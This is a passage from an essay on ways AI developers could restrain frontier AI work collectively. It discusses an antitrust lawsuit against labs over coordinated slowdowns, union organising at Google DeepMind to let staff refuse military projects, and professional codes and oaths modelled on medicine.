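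The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They also object to what the complaint calls swapping "individual accountability" for "collective restraint". People in the industry think slowing down alone is futile, so the lawsuit challenges the kind of restraint that might work.

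To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed to act together, because American courts don't treat similar behavior by rivals as a conspiracy on its own. Four executives who praise the same essay on the same day may have done so independently. But if the plaintiffs can show an agreement, good intentions may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule in the American engineers' code of ethics that stopped members from bidding against one another on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids led to unsafe buildings. The court held that a belief that competition is dangerous can't justify restricting it.

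A conditional commitment such as "We will stay below this limit if you do" is useful because it is precise and the other side can accept it, but those features also make it look like a contract between competitors. Vague public support for a slower pace is safer in court but does much less to reassure a rival.

Amodei foresaw the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Felstead thinks the possibility of a case can deter labs from cooperating, even if the fear is unfounded. He notes that in 2024 the federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had recognised that it could benefit consumers. He suggests new guidance, or a law modelled on existing ones that allow for joint research. A law that set the limits itself would avoid the antitrust question,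 since obeying it isn't a conspiracy. In November Amodei proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. President Trump has dismissed efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

The complaint also cites the staff statement of July 2026 as an early sign of coordination. The signers are not defendants, and they had asked the government to act, which American law generally lets competitors do together. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking for regulation. Still, an employee who signed because the statement seemed harmless has now seen lawyers quote it against her employer. An escrow of refusals across four companies would give those lawyers much more evidence of coordination.

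### Unions

A union can make refusal collective without a secret agent, and the law protects its members when they act together. It can also help bring about change outside the workplace. In July 1984 Mary Manning, a cashier at the Dunnes Stores supermarket in Dublin, followed her union's instruction not to handle South African goods and refused to sell two grapefruit. The shop suspended her, and a handful of colleagues went on strike with her for nearly three years. They were easy to replace, and other shops kept selling the fruit. In 1987 the Irish government banned imports of South African fruit and vegetables, so no shop could sell them.

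The most advanced attempt to organise among AI staff is at Google DeepMind in London, where many employees object to military contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) summarises *WIRED*'s report that two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes over union recognition. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, whose result would bind the company. A union official said that talks about voluntary recognition had made no progress because managers treated them as a box-ticking exercise. Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

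Union representation at DeepMind would cover about 1,000 people by *WIRED*'s count, and 1,200 according to Steinhorn (2026) in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. She reports that the organisers want staff to be able to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially technology that would let armies automate killing. Her newsletter belongs to an agency that supports workers' campaigns, and the current employees she quotes are anonymous, so her account leans towards the union. DeepMind's lawyers reply that staff may bargain only over matters such as pay, hours and holidays.

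The company has a point, because a vote for the union would not bring a right to refuse. A British union that wins recognition through the Central Arbitration Committee gains a right to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, and anything else depends on the employer's consent. American unions face a similar limit, because employers needn't bargain over what their business makes. The vote would give staff an organisation that could ask for a right to refuse and put pressure on the company if it said no.

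The difficulty depends on whether DeepMind can replace its researchers. Steinhorn's sources say that replacing them would be hard, that managers worry about losing staff, and that the company has had no layoffs for years. They want to organise now, before employers can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable. For them, the inevitability belief is a reason to act soon, and Amodei's account of how fast AI is taking over AI research suggests that they are right to hurry.

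The campaign's one result has come outside bargaining. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who helped to organise before she resigned over military work, published an employment contract with clauses that barred staff for life from criticising DeepMind. According to Steinhorn, the company is now looking to amend those clauses retroactively. As with OpenAI's exit terms in 2024, DeepMind could make this change on its own, and publicity was enough to make it start.

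Organising has become easier in Britain. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google will let another union, Prospect, recruit at its offices, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. In the United States, only 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematics belong to unions. Google staff there can join the Alphabet Workers Union, but the company doesn't recognise it for bargaining. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Americans in the field worry more about extinction than about military contracts, and that a few people at Anthropic were becoming more open to organising.

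Extinction risk would be harder for a union to address than military work. A refusal clause at DeepMind could let its staff avoid contributing to automated killing even if Palantir took the contract, and many of the organisers would count that as a success. The clause would do little for someone who fears that any company might build an uncontrollable AI, unless unions at several companies had the same one.

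### Codes and oaths

Unlike a union at a single workplace, a profession spans many companies. Strümke and colleagues want AI developers to adopt a binding code modelled on medicine's. They argue that someone who refuses to break such a code needn't fear the consequences, and that another member of the profession would be very unlikely to do the job instead. They also think laws come too late and can't cover everything that might go wrong.

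The evidence from executions only partly supports this argument. Nearly every anaesthesiologist in Missouri's search behaved as the argument predicts, but some American doctors broke the code and states protected them. Medical boards can also revoke doctors' licences, but AI research has no licences, and anyone in any country can train a model without joining a profession.

Scientists have jointly paused research without a licensing system. In July 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the following February. The American government then made similar rules a condition of its research grants. But the pause lasted only about seven months, few laboratories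 could do the work, and nobody was yet making money from it. Frontier AI companies are also few, but they would lose far more by pausing.

Software engineers already have a code of ethics, from the Association for Computing Machinery, but it doesn't seem to do much by itself. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a set of ethical dilemmas from software work. They told some participants to consider the code, and that group answered no differently from the rest.

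Bartling and Özdemir found signs that a clear norm can take away the replacement excuse, but their participants were responding to a norm that people already shared, and an oath for AI researchers can't create agreement where there is none. If researchers swore not to build dangerous systems, those who think Anthropic's models make the world safer would swear it in good faith and keep building them. Competition may also weaken a norm, as it did in the vaccine markets. Maurice Chiodo, who teaches ethics to mathematicians at Cambridge, calls a Hippocratic oath for mathematicians "necessary, but not sufficient" in his course notes *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). He also rewrites the replacement excuse to say that if you don't do it, someone else "*might* (or might not)".

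A code has a better chance on matters where nearly everyone in the field already agrees, such as faking a safety test or hiding an incident from an evaluator. It could also address replacement by having developers agree that when a colleague refuses a task on safety grounds, nobody else takes it over until someone independent has looked at her reasons. This would make stop-work authority a professional norm, and people who disagree about whether to build superintelligence could still sign the agreement. Judging by the Missouri figures, the rule would fail if even a few colleagues were willing to step in quietly, so the others would need a way to find out.
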